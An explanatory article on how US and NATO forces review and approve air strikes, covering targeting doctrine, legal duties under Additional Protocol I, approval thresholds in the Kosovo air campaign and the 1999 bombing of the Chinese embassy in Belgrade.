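# Who approves air strikes, and how fast: Kosovo, Iraq 2003, the war against ISIS and machine-generated targets

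## How an air strike is chosen, reviewed and approved

Targeting is the procedure armed forces use to decide what to attack, with which weapon and on whose authority. For an air strike, this means finding a target, checking what it is, estimating the harm to civilians nearby, taking legal advice and getting permission. The United States and its allies used versions of this procedure in Kosovo in 1999, in Iraq in 2003 and, from 2014, against the Islamic State group (ISIS). How long the checks took and how senior the approver was varied a good deal between and within those wars. Software that produces targets in large numbers has again raised questions about speed and seniority.

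The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' joint targeting doctrine, divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, analysts match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. The phases overlap. They describe how targeting should proceed, and commanders may depart from them in circumstances they judge exceptional.

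An imaginary enemy corps headquarters illustrates the phases. It is in an office building in the middle of a city, with apartment blocks across a narrow street. In the first case, there is plenty of time, so staff use deliberate targeting, in which they develop, review and schedule a target in advance, usually over days or weeks.

### From a building to a target on a list

The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in the campaign, begins by issuing guidance. It sets out the campaign's aims, the kinds of target to prioritize, and whether anyone more junior may validate targets or approve the final list. The last point determines how far up the chain of command later decisions must go.

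Intelligence analysts then study the enemy's command network and look for the parts it needs most. The headquarters is one of them, so an analyst opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning data and legal material on the building. American doctrine defines a target by its function for the enemy, so the folder needs evidence of what the building is used for. NATO's definition is wider and covers any area, object or person that a force can act on to produce a physical or psychological effect. The United States entered a reservation to that definition in a later edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine.

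The analysts also estimate how quickly the enemy could set up the same staff somewhere else, which affects whether the strike is worth making. A certified analyst measures the three-dimensional position of each aimpoint, the exact spot where a weapon should hit. Once the folder meets the command's standard, the headquarters goes on a list of candidate targets.

The next step is target validation, which in the broad sense means checking that the object at the coordinates matches its description in the folder and that forces may lawfully attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff split these checks in two. The check on identity happens mainly in vetting, when intelligence agencies outside the command examine the evidence that the building is a headquarters. Vetting is optional. The commander asks for it when the risk of a mistake is high or the building may also have a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs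 advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. If the agencies have doubts, they tell the commander how uncertain the target is, but their doubts do not block the strike.

A validation board then checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot. A building can pass this legal check based on a description that nobody outside the command has tested.

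Staff also check the site against the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Some are listed because the law protects them, others because an attack would damage relations with another government. Germany noted in a reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* that an attack on a listed place does not always break the law, since a place may be listed for policy reasons alone.

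The validated headquarters goes on the joint target list or, if someone has attached a condition such as a ban on cluster munitions, the restricted target list. It does not yet have an attack date. The commander of the air forces has to nominate it for a particular period of operations, and staff rank it against every other nomination in a draft priority list. If the draft holds more targets than the available aircraft can attack, some validated targets have to wait.

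### Estimating the harm and reducing it

Specialists called weaponeers work out what size and number of bombs, and which fuze, would put the headquarters out of action. Each option needs its own collateral damage estimation, a partly automated procedure that uses the weapon's effects and the people likely to be nearby to predict harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The commander reads these estimates alongside the weapon options.

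*Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), a set of Pentagon briefing slides dated two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, gives the example of a military headquarters with civilian housing inside the area that the weapon could damage. Planners first assess the potential for collateral damage as high. They then have five ways to reduce it: a smaller weapon, a different fuze, a shifted aimpoint, a limit on the angle and direction of attack, and a time of day when few people are about. With these changes the assessment falls to low, and the strike still achieves its military purpose.

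This example was drawn for a briefing and involves no trade-offs. With real apartment blocks, the ways of reducing civilian harm can conflict. The street is emptiest at night, when the flats are full. A bomb small enough to spare the flats may leave a command post in the basement working. Somebody then has to judge how much civilian harm destroying the command post would justify, which is partly a legal question.

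### The three legal duties

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and the staff on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. Lawyers may have only minutes to give advice, but the legal duties stay the same. They come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 repeats the protection of civilians and adds a proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule applies to what the attacker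 could expect beforehand, so the number of people a strike actually kills does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

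A corps headquarters is plainly a military objective, so distinction depends on whether the imaginary building really is the headquarters. The flats across the street raise the question of proportionality. Most of the analysts' and weaponeers' work so far falls under precautions.

Much depends on the word "feasible", which Article 57 does not define. Several states declared, when they ratified the Protocol, that they take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. On that reading, how much checking the duty requires depends on the time available. Watching the entrance for three days may be feasible if a headquarters is staying where it is, but not if it will be gone in an hour. The case is harder when the target would have stayed put and the hurry came from the attacker's own schedule. It seems difficult to argue that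 a check was not feasible merely because someone wanted more strikes that day, though the text does not explicitly settle the matter.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it. American officials accept much of the content as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect commanders to use the collateral damage estimate when they apply the principle of proportionality. American officials dispute some provisions, including the rule in Article 57 that an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military value should pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The International Committee of the Red Cross treats all three duties as binding on every state in its 2005 study of customary law.

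### Who may approve the strike

Target engagement authority is the power to approve a given strike, and the term also refers to the person who holds it. In a deliberate strike, several people share this authority. The joint force commander approves the priority list or lets a subordinate do so. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the air commander then passes engagement authority for the planned missions to the crews who will fly them, within the limits of their orders and the rules of engagement. The pilot sent to bomb the headquarters therefore has authority to release the bomb, but commanders well above the pilot's rank made the main decision days earlier.

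Delegation means giving a lower level of command the power to approve a class of strikes. It usually comes with a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority. Suppose, with invented figures, that the air commander may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths and the joint force commander up to fifteen. A strike on the headquarters that is expected to kill eight civilians would go to the joint force commander, but if the weaponeers found a smaller bomb that lowered the estimate to four, the air commander could approve it.

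According to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorise any target in the 2003 Iraq war with an estimate above thirty civilian casualties. Such a threshold determines who decides on a strike. It is neither a limit on lawful deaths nor an allowance for them. A strike expected to kill forty civilians may be lawful if the military gain is great enough, and the higher authority may well approve it. Even a strike with two expected deaths is unlawful if the gain is trivial, or if the attacker could have avoided both deaths by waiting until the afternoon. Raising the threshold reduces the number of strikes that a senior person reviews, without changing the law.

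The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a casualty estimate alone to decide whether a strike is approved or referred upwards. Expected casualties are one of several grounds for sending a target to the Defense Secretary or the President, along with diplomatic damage, environmental harm and a hostile public reaction. Even so, a fixed casualty threshold gives planners who want a quick answer a reason to get the estimate below it. They may do this by choosing a more suitable weapon, which is the system's purpose, or by making optimistic assumptions about who is at home.

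Once the commander approves the list, staff add the headquarters to the air tasking order, the daily schedule that assigns aircraft and weapons to targets. Each order covers about 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so several are in progress at once. The squadron checks the coordinates, elevations, fuze settings and collateral damage instructions it receives. The headquarters could move out and a family could move in while the order is being prepared, so shortly before the attack someone should also confirm that the target is still valid and that there is positive identification, the required degree of certainty that an object or person is a lawful military target.

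After the strike, analysts carry out battle damage assessment. They ask what the bombs destroyed, whether the building can still serve as a headquarters, and how its loss affected the enemy's command network. They also assess the weapons' performance and any collateral damage, and may recommend a second attack.

### The same headquarters with an hour to spare

Now suppose that the corps staff left the office building overnight. In the morning a drone crew sees their vehicles outside a hotel across town, and analysts expect them to move again within the hour. This calls for dynamic targeting: striking targets found or chosen too late for the planned schedule, with review compressed to hours or minutes. The hotel is every bit as immobile as the office building was. As the U.S. Air Force points out, it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with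 mobile ones. The difference lies in when the staff learn of the target. (Older documents have "planned" and "immediate" for the two categories, which the Joint Chiefs renamed when they revised the 2002 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*.)

An on-call strike is a middle case. If the planners had known that the corps staff sometimes used the hotel, they could have studied the building in advance and left only the timing of the strike open.

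For an unexpected target like the hotel, the sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The drone crew detects the vehicles. Other sensors confirm what they are and exactly where they are, and keep watching them. Nearly all of the review used in deliberate targeting has to fit into the fourth step, "target". Staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, validate the target, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and obtain approval. They do several of these at the same time if they can. There is still a legal review, but at a pace that Major General Stanley McChrystal, quoted by Human Rights Watch, called "much accelerated".

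Some steps of deliberate targeting are skipped. The joint targeting coordination board, where the services argue over priorities, deals with future operations, so it does not review the hotel or weigh it against other targets for the next day's list. Vetting by outside agencies is optional even when there are weeks to plan, and is unlikely for a building that nobody was considering that morning. Other steps are combined, since a single armed drone can find, identify, track, strike and assess a target, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a much abbreviated process of coordination and approval.

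The U.S. Air Force holds that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of the steps, not in their substance. The Joint Chiefs also require the same general standards, but they concede that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail, and they count it as fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements. The Joint Chiefs' account seems more realistic, because in an hour analysts can probably establish that military vehicles are parked outside a building but are much less likely to learn how many people are asleep inside. Outsiders can't easily judge how far the detailed procedures make up for this, because the manual that contains them, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

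The official way to save time is to decide as much as possible beforehand. A time-sensitive target is a high-priority target, such as a leader, that forces must strike within a short period or lose. Only the joint force commander may put a target or set of targets in that category, after weighing and accepting the higher risk. If enemy corps headquarters are on the list, nobody has to debate whether one is worth bombing when it is found. But the commander had approved only a kind of target. Nobody could have approved the hotel, or assessed the danger to its guests and the houses behind it, before knowing it was the target.

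Approval power tends to move down the ranks for the same reason. The U.S. Air Force recommends placing it with whichever command post has the best view of the situation and direct contact with the crews. The air commander may pass it to the director of the operations centre or the head of its current-operations staff. The Air Force warns that people caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", hitting whatever comes up without considering the purpose of the campaign.

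Casualty thresholds still apply, but when time is short, referring a strike to higher authority may mean losing the target. The referral for the office building took one day out of several. With only forty minutes left to strike the hotel, the chance may pass before an answer arrives. Commanders who lose targets this way have a reason to ask for a higher threshold, or for the authority to decide themselves.

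## Kosovo 1999: targets approved by governments

NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia for 78 days, from 24 March to 9 June 1999. Yugoslavia by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, and Kosovo was a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority. Yugoslav forces were killing and expelling Albanians there, and NATO wanted to make President Slobodan Milosevic stop and withdraw his forces. The alliance had 19 members and acted only when all of them agreed. For most fixed targets, such as barracks, bridges and refineries, officials above the commanding general made the final decision on a strike, and often these were presidents and prime ministers.

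### Fifty targets for two days

NATO began with about fifty approved targets and expected to hit them in two days. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, interviewed more than fifty people who had helped lead the campaign. Its *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) traces many of the later difficulties to the expectation of a short campaign. NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces for three weeks in 1995, a peace agreement had followed, and alliance members believed that a few days of strikes would now be enough. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Benjamin Lambeth, 2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force, argues that they misread Bosnia, because the Bosnian Serbs were already losing on the ground in 1995 and Milosevic was much less attached to Bosnia than to Kosovo.

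General Wesley Clark, the American officer who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told planners he would give them only 48 hours for the campaign, though he later wrote that he had suspected all along it would be long. He seems to have kept the plan short because he thought the governments would not accept anything longer, and he may have been right. Some senior US officials told GAO they doubted the bombing would have begun if certain allies had foreseen almost three months of it.

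The first list held 51 targets: 35 in the air defence system, 14 army, police or command facilities, and two industrial sites. NATO took three nights to attack them, and Milosevic did not yield. At the end of the first week Clark had only a hundred approved targets, and no organisation was ready to produce more. The US task force in charge of targeting had started without intelligence and planning sections, which a short campaign with a finished target list was not expected to need. According to Lambeth, NATO had no smooth process for developing and reviewing targets until late April.

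### From the analysts to the prime ministers

Work on a fixed target usually started with analysts at Molesworth, an air base in England, who gathered satellite and drone images and other intelligence. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at US European Command in Stuttgart built the target folder, and lawyers and a target coordination board reviewed it. Admiral James Ellis, who ran the US task force from Naples, then sent a recommendation to Clark, who personally checked each target against the limits NATO's governments had set.

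Clark held posts in both the American and NATO commands. Targets that needed more than his approval went to Washington, and often to the North Atlantic Council, where all 19 members were represented, or to individual capitals. Approved targets went back to Ellis, whose air and naval planners assigned aimpoints and worked out several weapon options for each. Political leaders could still withdraw a target at that stage, and some crews were already in the air when the cancellation came. Clark recalled telephoning Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, at the last minute to plead, "You've got to help me with target 183."

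The council voted on moving from one phase of the campaign to the next and on new categories of target, but it did not usually review individual targets. By Lambeth's account, only the United States, Britain and France did that. They claimed the right to review any target that was politically significant or in an area where the risk to civilians was high, and France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the NATO air commander, recalled in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that the decisions were made in Rome and Berlin as well as Washington, London and Paris.

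Both accounts may be right, because an ally could also keep its own forces out of a strike. Each day Short sent out the air tasking order and waited while the allies asked their capitals whether their crews could accept the targets assigned to them. American aircraft based in Britain needed British approval too. Short had to cancel the strike if a refusal came late, but if it came early he could give the target to a country with a less restrictive view of the law. But according to Short, a French veto could put a bridge off limits to every air force in the alliance.

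The United States used its own process, outside this system, for its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles, and the Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of missions from the allies. Targets in the American process still went to outside review if they were politically significant or close to civilians.

The allies had several reasons for wanting a say in choosing targets. Some feared punishing Yugoslav civilians, having to pay for reconstruction, or turning their own voters against the war. One government had historic and religious ties to the Serbs, and another was a coalition in which some members wanted the bombing to stop. In April the Los Angeles Times' *Will NATO Be Able to Survive the War?* reported that Greece and Italy were already demanding an interruption to the bombing. NATO could hardly ignore them, since it relied on Italian air bases and needed Greek cooperation to operate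 in landlocked Macedonia. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, adds that no NATO country had an overriding national interest in Kosovo. That made governments cautious and wary of anything that would make it hard to withdraw.

### Two more weeks

Review at these higher levels often added two weeks to a target's approval, seven times as long as the whole operation was supposed to last. The commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, and 495 of them, about 64 per cent, needed higher approval. More than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended. GAO took the first two figures from a targeting study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy.

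The governments delegated more as the war went on. After the first week, according to Lambeth, the council gave Clark blanket approval to attack air defences, command posts, forces in the field and supplies, while more sensitive targets still went to Washington, London and Paris. Later in the operation, according to GAO, the commanding general could approve mobile targets, and fixed targets where a strike might cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties, which normally include the wounded as well as the dead. Over the whole war, almost two-thirds of the fixed targets went to higher authorities for approval, so many must have counted as sensitive or risky.

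Short believed that political leaders should approve whole categories of target, such as power grids or command posts, name any individual sites they wanted spared, and leave the rest to the air commander. Instead, leaders approved targets one at a time and at irregular intervals. One official told GAO that planners had submitted several targets at an oil refinery to stop production there, but only some were approved, so the strike did not completely disable the refinery. Other officials said the process could not supply enough targets for the aircraft available.

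Some senior officials estimated that all this, together with the cautious start, made the war two or three times longer than necessary. They argued that gradual bombing gave Yugoslav forces time to adjust and may have led Milosevic to underestimate the alliance's resolve. Some also thought it increased the damage in Yugoslavia, because NATO ended up bombing targets of little military value that it would not have needed to hit after a heavier opening. Short called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

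These estimates come from officers defending their own doctrine, and no one can test them. The officers wanted a faster war that began with strikes on headquarters in downtown Belgrade and the bridges over the Danube. It might have worked, but even Lambeth, who shares most of the airmen's frustration, says that we may never know exactly why Milosevic gave in. Besides the bombing, he cites the loss of Russian support, Milosevic's indictment for war crimes and the growing prospect of a ground invasion. None of these was in place in March, so heavier bombing in the first week would have had to succeed without them.

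Governments caused only part of the delay. Weather and "other considerations", which included allied refusals, stopped up to half of the missions proposed in the first week. Clark and Short also disagreed about what to bomb, and individual targets went through senior review within the military too. By one account, Clark went through the target list entry by entry in video conferences, asking "Isn't that an apartment building?" or whether planners could move an aimpoint by a hundred feet.

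### What the governments got in return

The alliance held together for 78 days and got its terms, and GAO accepts that departing from American doctrine may have helped hold it together. The US Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate afterwards that the operation would have been impossible without the allies' bases, transit rights and diplomatic support. This seriously weakens the commanders' complaint, because they compare the actual war with a quicker one fought from the same bases, some of which might not have remained available for a quicker war. Lambeth criticises Clark for running the air war in such detail, but considers keeping the support of the other 18 allies a remarkable accomplishment.

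The evidence that political control protected civilians is more mixed. By Short's account, on a Saturday about fifty days into the war, two F-16s bombed a bridge outside the city of Nis in daylight, and it collapsed into the river. It was market day, and about twenty civilians were on or near the bridge. The highest levels of NATO then ordered that bridges be bombed only between ten at night and three in the morning, and never on weekends, holidays or market days. Short objected that Milosevic would work out the timetable within 48 hours and that crews would face several times the risk.

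That risk was real, but daytime strikes also endangered civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign*, published in February 2000 after visits to 42 bombed sites, linked 43 of 90 deadly incidents to daytime attacks and 13 to attacks on bridges. Timing strikes for hours when few civilians are nearby is a routine precaution, but NATO adopted it here only after a political reaction to an attack that had gone wrong.

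The White House intervened in a similar way in mid-May, when it ordered American forces to stop using cluster bombs after the weapons killed civilians in Nis on 7 May. British aircraft, which the order did not cover, continued to use them.

High-level approval did not guarantee that a target was legitimate. Human Rights Watch judged that nine of the deadly incidents came from attacks on illegitimate, non-military targets, including the Serbian state broadcaster's headquarters, a Belgrade heating plant and seven bridges. Several of these were the kind of urban target that Washington, London and Paris had reserved for their own approval. NATO also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, despite the many layers of review.

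### Two thousand targets

In April Clark asked for almost 400 more American aircraft, which would bring the total to about 800. Ellis and Short advised against it because they didn't have the bases or enough approved targets. Clark went ahead, mainly to show Milosevic how much more air power NATO could still use. The reinforcements arrived in stages until the end of the war. Nardulli and colleagues estimate that by then NATO could have flown about 1,000 sorties a day. It flew many fewer, mainly because it lacked suitable targets and the weather was poor on some days.

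Clark also pressed his staff for a longer list, at first asking them to identify 5,000 candidate targets. The planners convinced him that Serbia did not contain 5,000 legitimate aimpoints, so he set a new goal of 2,000, which some of them mocked as "T2K". One participant told the writer Michael Ignatieff that when staff said they would destroy whatever targets they received, Clark replied, "You don't get it. You develop the targets."

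Clark confirmed the figure in his memoirs and defended it as "a large round number", big enough to get past the daily struggle over how many targets had approval. That motive is more reasonable than the nickname suggests. When governments approve targets slowly, one at a time, a commander needs many candidates in reserve so that aircraft have something to attack the next day. But the goal came from the needs of the approval process, not from a study of what Yugoslavia's forces depended on.

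As a result, planners chose some targets that had no connection with Yugoslavia's military capability, according to Lambeth, who draws on the military analyst William Arkin and on interviews with planners. At times they chose a target mainly because the aimpoint was safely away from civilian homes. An American officer who joined the air operations centre midway through the war was told on arrival that there was no plan. Short called the less worthwhile targets "stop signs and fire hydrants", and concluded that about half of the approved targets were of questionable value.

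Planning for individual targets became more careful. Staff sorted candidates into four tiers by risk of collateral damage. For a given weapon and angle of impact, they could predict how far the blast would reach and how far broken glass would fly with enough force to pierce skin. Civilian leaders often approved strikes in built-up areas, including central Belgrade, because of these predictions, but could not use them to judge whether a strike was worth making. In the last ten days of the war, Short received instructions to attack only targets with a potential for low collateral damage, but no guidance about the effect on Milosevic.

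Officials who judge targets mainly by the harm a strike would cause will readily approve a target that would do little harm to hit but has no military value. The duty of distinction does not allow such a strike.

Clark probably never got near 2,000. The commanding general's 778 approved fixed targets and the 150 more in the queue add up to less than half that. The comparison is rough, because one target can contain several aimpoints and the sources do not always specify whether their figures are for targets or aimpoints.

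### Strikes on moving forces

Strikes on tanks and troops in Kosovo went through a much shorter approval process. In late March the council authorised heavier attacks on Yugoslav forces there, and officials in the capitals did not review each vehicle. Short says he could decide on mobile targets himself, although GAO says the commanding general received that authority later in the operation. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter of Lambeth's book, describes what planners called "flex" targeting, in which aircraft took off without assigned coordinates and searched for certain types of target or went where the operations centre or an airborne controller sent them. Crews normally stayed above 15,000 feet until Short or a representative approved the use of weapons and an airborne controller took over.

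Short did not want to use this freedom. He thought that aircraft would find few dispersed tanks in wooded, mountainous country without a ground army to force the tanks into the open, and that the danger of hitting refugees was enormous. Clark overruled him. Yugoslav troops in Kosovo were carrying out the expulsions that NATO had gone to war to stop, and the governments much preferred attacking those troops to punishing Serbs in general. So NATO's political leaders pressed hardest for strikes on the targets that were hardest to identify, and they had the least control over each of those strikes.

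On 14 April NATO aircraft repeatedly bombed refugees along a twelve-mile stretch of road between Djakovica and Decane in western Kosovo. The attacks began at 1:30 p.m. and lasted about two hours. Human Rights Watch documented 73 civilians killed and 36 injured.

NATO's explanation changed almost daily. At first officials said pilots had attacked only military vehicles, and some suggested that Serb forces had killed the civilians. The next day NATO acknowledged that one aircraft had apparently bombed a civilian vehicle. It then admitted that an F-16 pilot had mistaken civilian vehicles for military trucks. On 19 April it said about a dozen aircraft had attacked two convoys with nine bombs. Human Rights Watch found no basis for describing the convoys as military, although two witnesses said military vehicles were among the refugees.

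Short later defended the F-16 pilot, who had been flying at 450 miles an hour in bad weather and under fire, with one chance to identify the vehicles. Short had to watch the tape five times before he could see that they were tractors pulling wagons. His defense is a believable account of a single mistaken attack, but it does not explain two hours of bombing by a dozen aircraft, in which later crews and their controllers had time to question the first crew's report. A government minister looking at the same tape would probably have done no better than Short. A crew flying slower or lower might have, but NATO kept its aircraft high to protect them from anti-aircraft fire. It later lowered the minimum altitude over Kosovo so that crews could identify vehicles more accurately. Human Rights Watch thought that altitude had contributed to the mistake at Djakovica, but found too little evidence to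 say how much it mattered in the attacks on convoys generally.

Short also told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones. It is unclear when he gave that order, and further attacks killed refugees and bus passengers in May. Yugoslav forces took advantage of NATO's caution. In an article from NDU Press (2019), an American pilot recalls watching Serbian troops take civilian vehicles, which the rules of engagement protected, and drive them from village to village to continue the expulsions.

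The deadliest incident was at Korisa on the night of 13 May, when ten bombs killed as many as 87 displaced people in a wood. NATO said an airborne controller had confirmed dug-in military positions immediately before the attack, and the controller may well have been right. Human Rights Watch found some evidence that Yugoslav forces had gathered the civilians there as a human shield, but still faulted NATO for not checking whether civilians were present.

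### The civilian toll

Human Rights Watch confirmed that NATO bombing killed between 488 and 527 civilians in 90 incidents. It knew the number and names of the dead in 69 of those incidents. American officials spoke of only twenty to thirty incidents of collateral damage. Yugoslav government estimates of the dead ranged from 1,200 to 5,000, but Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) pointed out that the foreign ministry's detailed account listed only around 400. The count of about 500 is the best supported, though Human Rights Watch accepts that it may be incomplete. The organisation concluded that NATO had violated humanitarian law but found no evidence of war crimes. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also reviewed whether NATO had committed war crimes.

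The deaths were not spread evenly:

| Place | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 32 | 278–317 |
| Serbia outside Kosovo | 55 | 201 |
| Montenegro | 3 | 8 |

An average incident in Kosovo killed about nine people, against fewer than four in the rest of Serbia. Most of the Kosovo incidents involved mobile targets or forces in the field, whereas NATO's targets elsewhere were mainly fixed sites that had gone through the long review. This fits the view that slow approval saved lives, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval. The Kosovo total includes more than twenty people killed in attacks on Dubrava prison, a fixed site. Hundreds of thousands of people were fleeing through Kosovo, often on the roads that Yugoslav forces were using, so any strike there would have endangered civilians more than one on a barracks in Serbia, whoever approved it.

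## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber that had flown from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav forces. The bombs landed where the crew aimed them. They killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured at least twenty other people.

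The people who confused the embassy with the directorate worked in offices and had several weeks, whereas the F-16 pilot near Djakovica had one chance to identify the vehicles below him. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, and John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, attributed the error to three failures: an officer used a bad method to find the directorate, the databases had the embassy in the wrong place, and nobody who reviewed the target noticed either mistake.

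### From a street address to a set of coordinates

The CIA knew the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2. Intelligence officials at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) said that several sources had supplied it and that it was probably right. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, so in mid-April an intelligence officer tried to find the address on two commercial city maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the directorate. The 1989 map was made before the embassy moved to New Belgrade, the 1996 map did not show the embassy at all, and the 1997 map showed the embassy at its former site in Old Belgrade and an unnamed building at its new one.

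The officer resorted to a technique that soldiers use to estimate the position of a distant point. *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (Pickering, 1999), the official American explanation to the Chinese government, describes it most fully. The officer marked three places whose addresses he knew: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. He drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that the house numbers at the two ends of each line would match.

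This method works only if parallel streets have the same sequence of numbers, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the sequence continues when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong for New Belgrade. The officer picked a building on a small side street, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

The technique could still have helped narrow the search to a few blocks, which someone who knew the city could then have checked. But the officer's estimate went into the target file as if it were a measurement and from then on, in Tenet's phrase, "took on the mantle of fact".

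### Why each review missed the error

The CIA held three meetings on the nomination, but nobody explained or asked how the officer had found the building. The agency had no written procedure for this work because it had never before assembled a complete target package by itself and sent it to the military. The package contained no warning that the location was an estimate. It went up to the agency's associate deputy director for military support, and Tenet told the committee that he would have approved it too, assuming that his staff had already settled such questions.

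According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), written two weeks after the strike, the agency's Balkan specialists followed the email discussion about the directorate but did not take part because they knew nothing that would have corrected the mistake.

The CIA then sent the package to the Pentagon and US European Command at the same time. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, told the committee that several intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington before it went forward for approval, but they did not evaluate this one. The proposal looked finished when it reached the Pentagon from the command in Europe, and Pentagon staff took it at face value. The New York Times later investigated the strike. A summary by the media-criticism group FAIR, *New York Times reports on embassy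 bombing investigation*, suggests that the confusion arose partly because the CIA analyst had downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it off on his own initiative, which made the nomination look more advanced than it was.

Reviewers at European Command checked the coordinates by comparing the figures in the target file with an entry in a database, and the two agreed. Tenet called the process circular because an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made the government's maps, had put that entry into the database for the same target.

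Staff also searched several databases for protected places near the coordinates. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy gave the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Searching more than one database helped little because, as Pickering admitted, the target databases and the no-strike list had not been compiled independently, and the old address had spread from one to another.

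Satellite photographs showed no flag or seal on the building. The officials at the Department of Defense briefing described a block of five or six storeys with a low extension and a fence, which could easily have been a government office. A senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that it did not look remotely like a warehouse or a Serbian government building, but he said this after everyone knew it was the embassy. An analyst who had been told to expect an administrative headquarters would probably have seen nothing odd in the picture.

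Planners estimated the collateral damage carefully, but for the wrong building. They noticed a sports facility nearby and scheduled the attack for midnight, when it would be empty. Hamre mentioned this as something they had got right. But the Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* reported that the embassy contained living quarters for its staff, so many of them were likely to be there at midnight.

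The senior officers who gave final approval asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how its loss would affect the Yugoslav war effort and how to limit the damage. They did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right. General Jean-Pierre Kelche, the French chief of defence staff, had a chance to object, but he told the New York Times that he had raised no objection because he understood the target to be an arms store.

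### Several reviews of the same record

At least four groups of people examined this target. Whether that amounted to four checks depends on what they compared the location with.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer who checks a location against new evidence, such as a telephone directory or a former resident's memory, misses one error in ten. If four reviewers each use different evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss the same error only once in 10,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all compare the file with a database entry that came from the same estimate, they will miss a wrong estimate every time, however many reviewers there are. The comparison at European Command was worth making because it could have caught a mistyped digit, but it could not have shown that the officer had chosen the wrong building.

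Having many reviewers may even have made things worse. "Everybody assumed someone else would validate it," Tenet told the committee.

The no-strike search was a different kind of check because the embassy's address was a separate fact from the directorate's. Tenet called the poor databases the "critical linchpin" of the failure and argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. That was true in this case only because the officer had happened to pick a protected building. If he had picked a block of flats or an insurance office, a perfect no-strike list might have raised no alarm. A reporter at the Pentagon briefing three days after the strike made much the same point, saying that the first error was not about where the Chinese embassy was and that the building could have been something else. An up-to-date no-strike list is a useful safeguard, but planners still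 need to establish what is at the coordinates.

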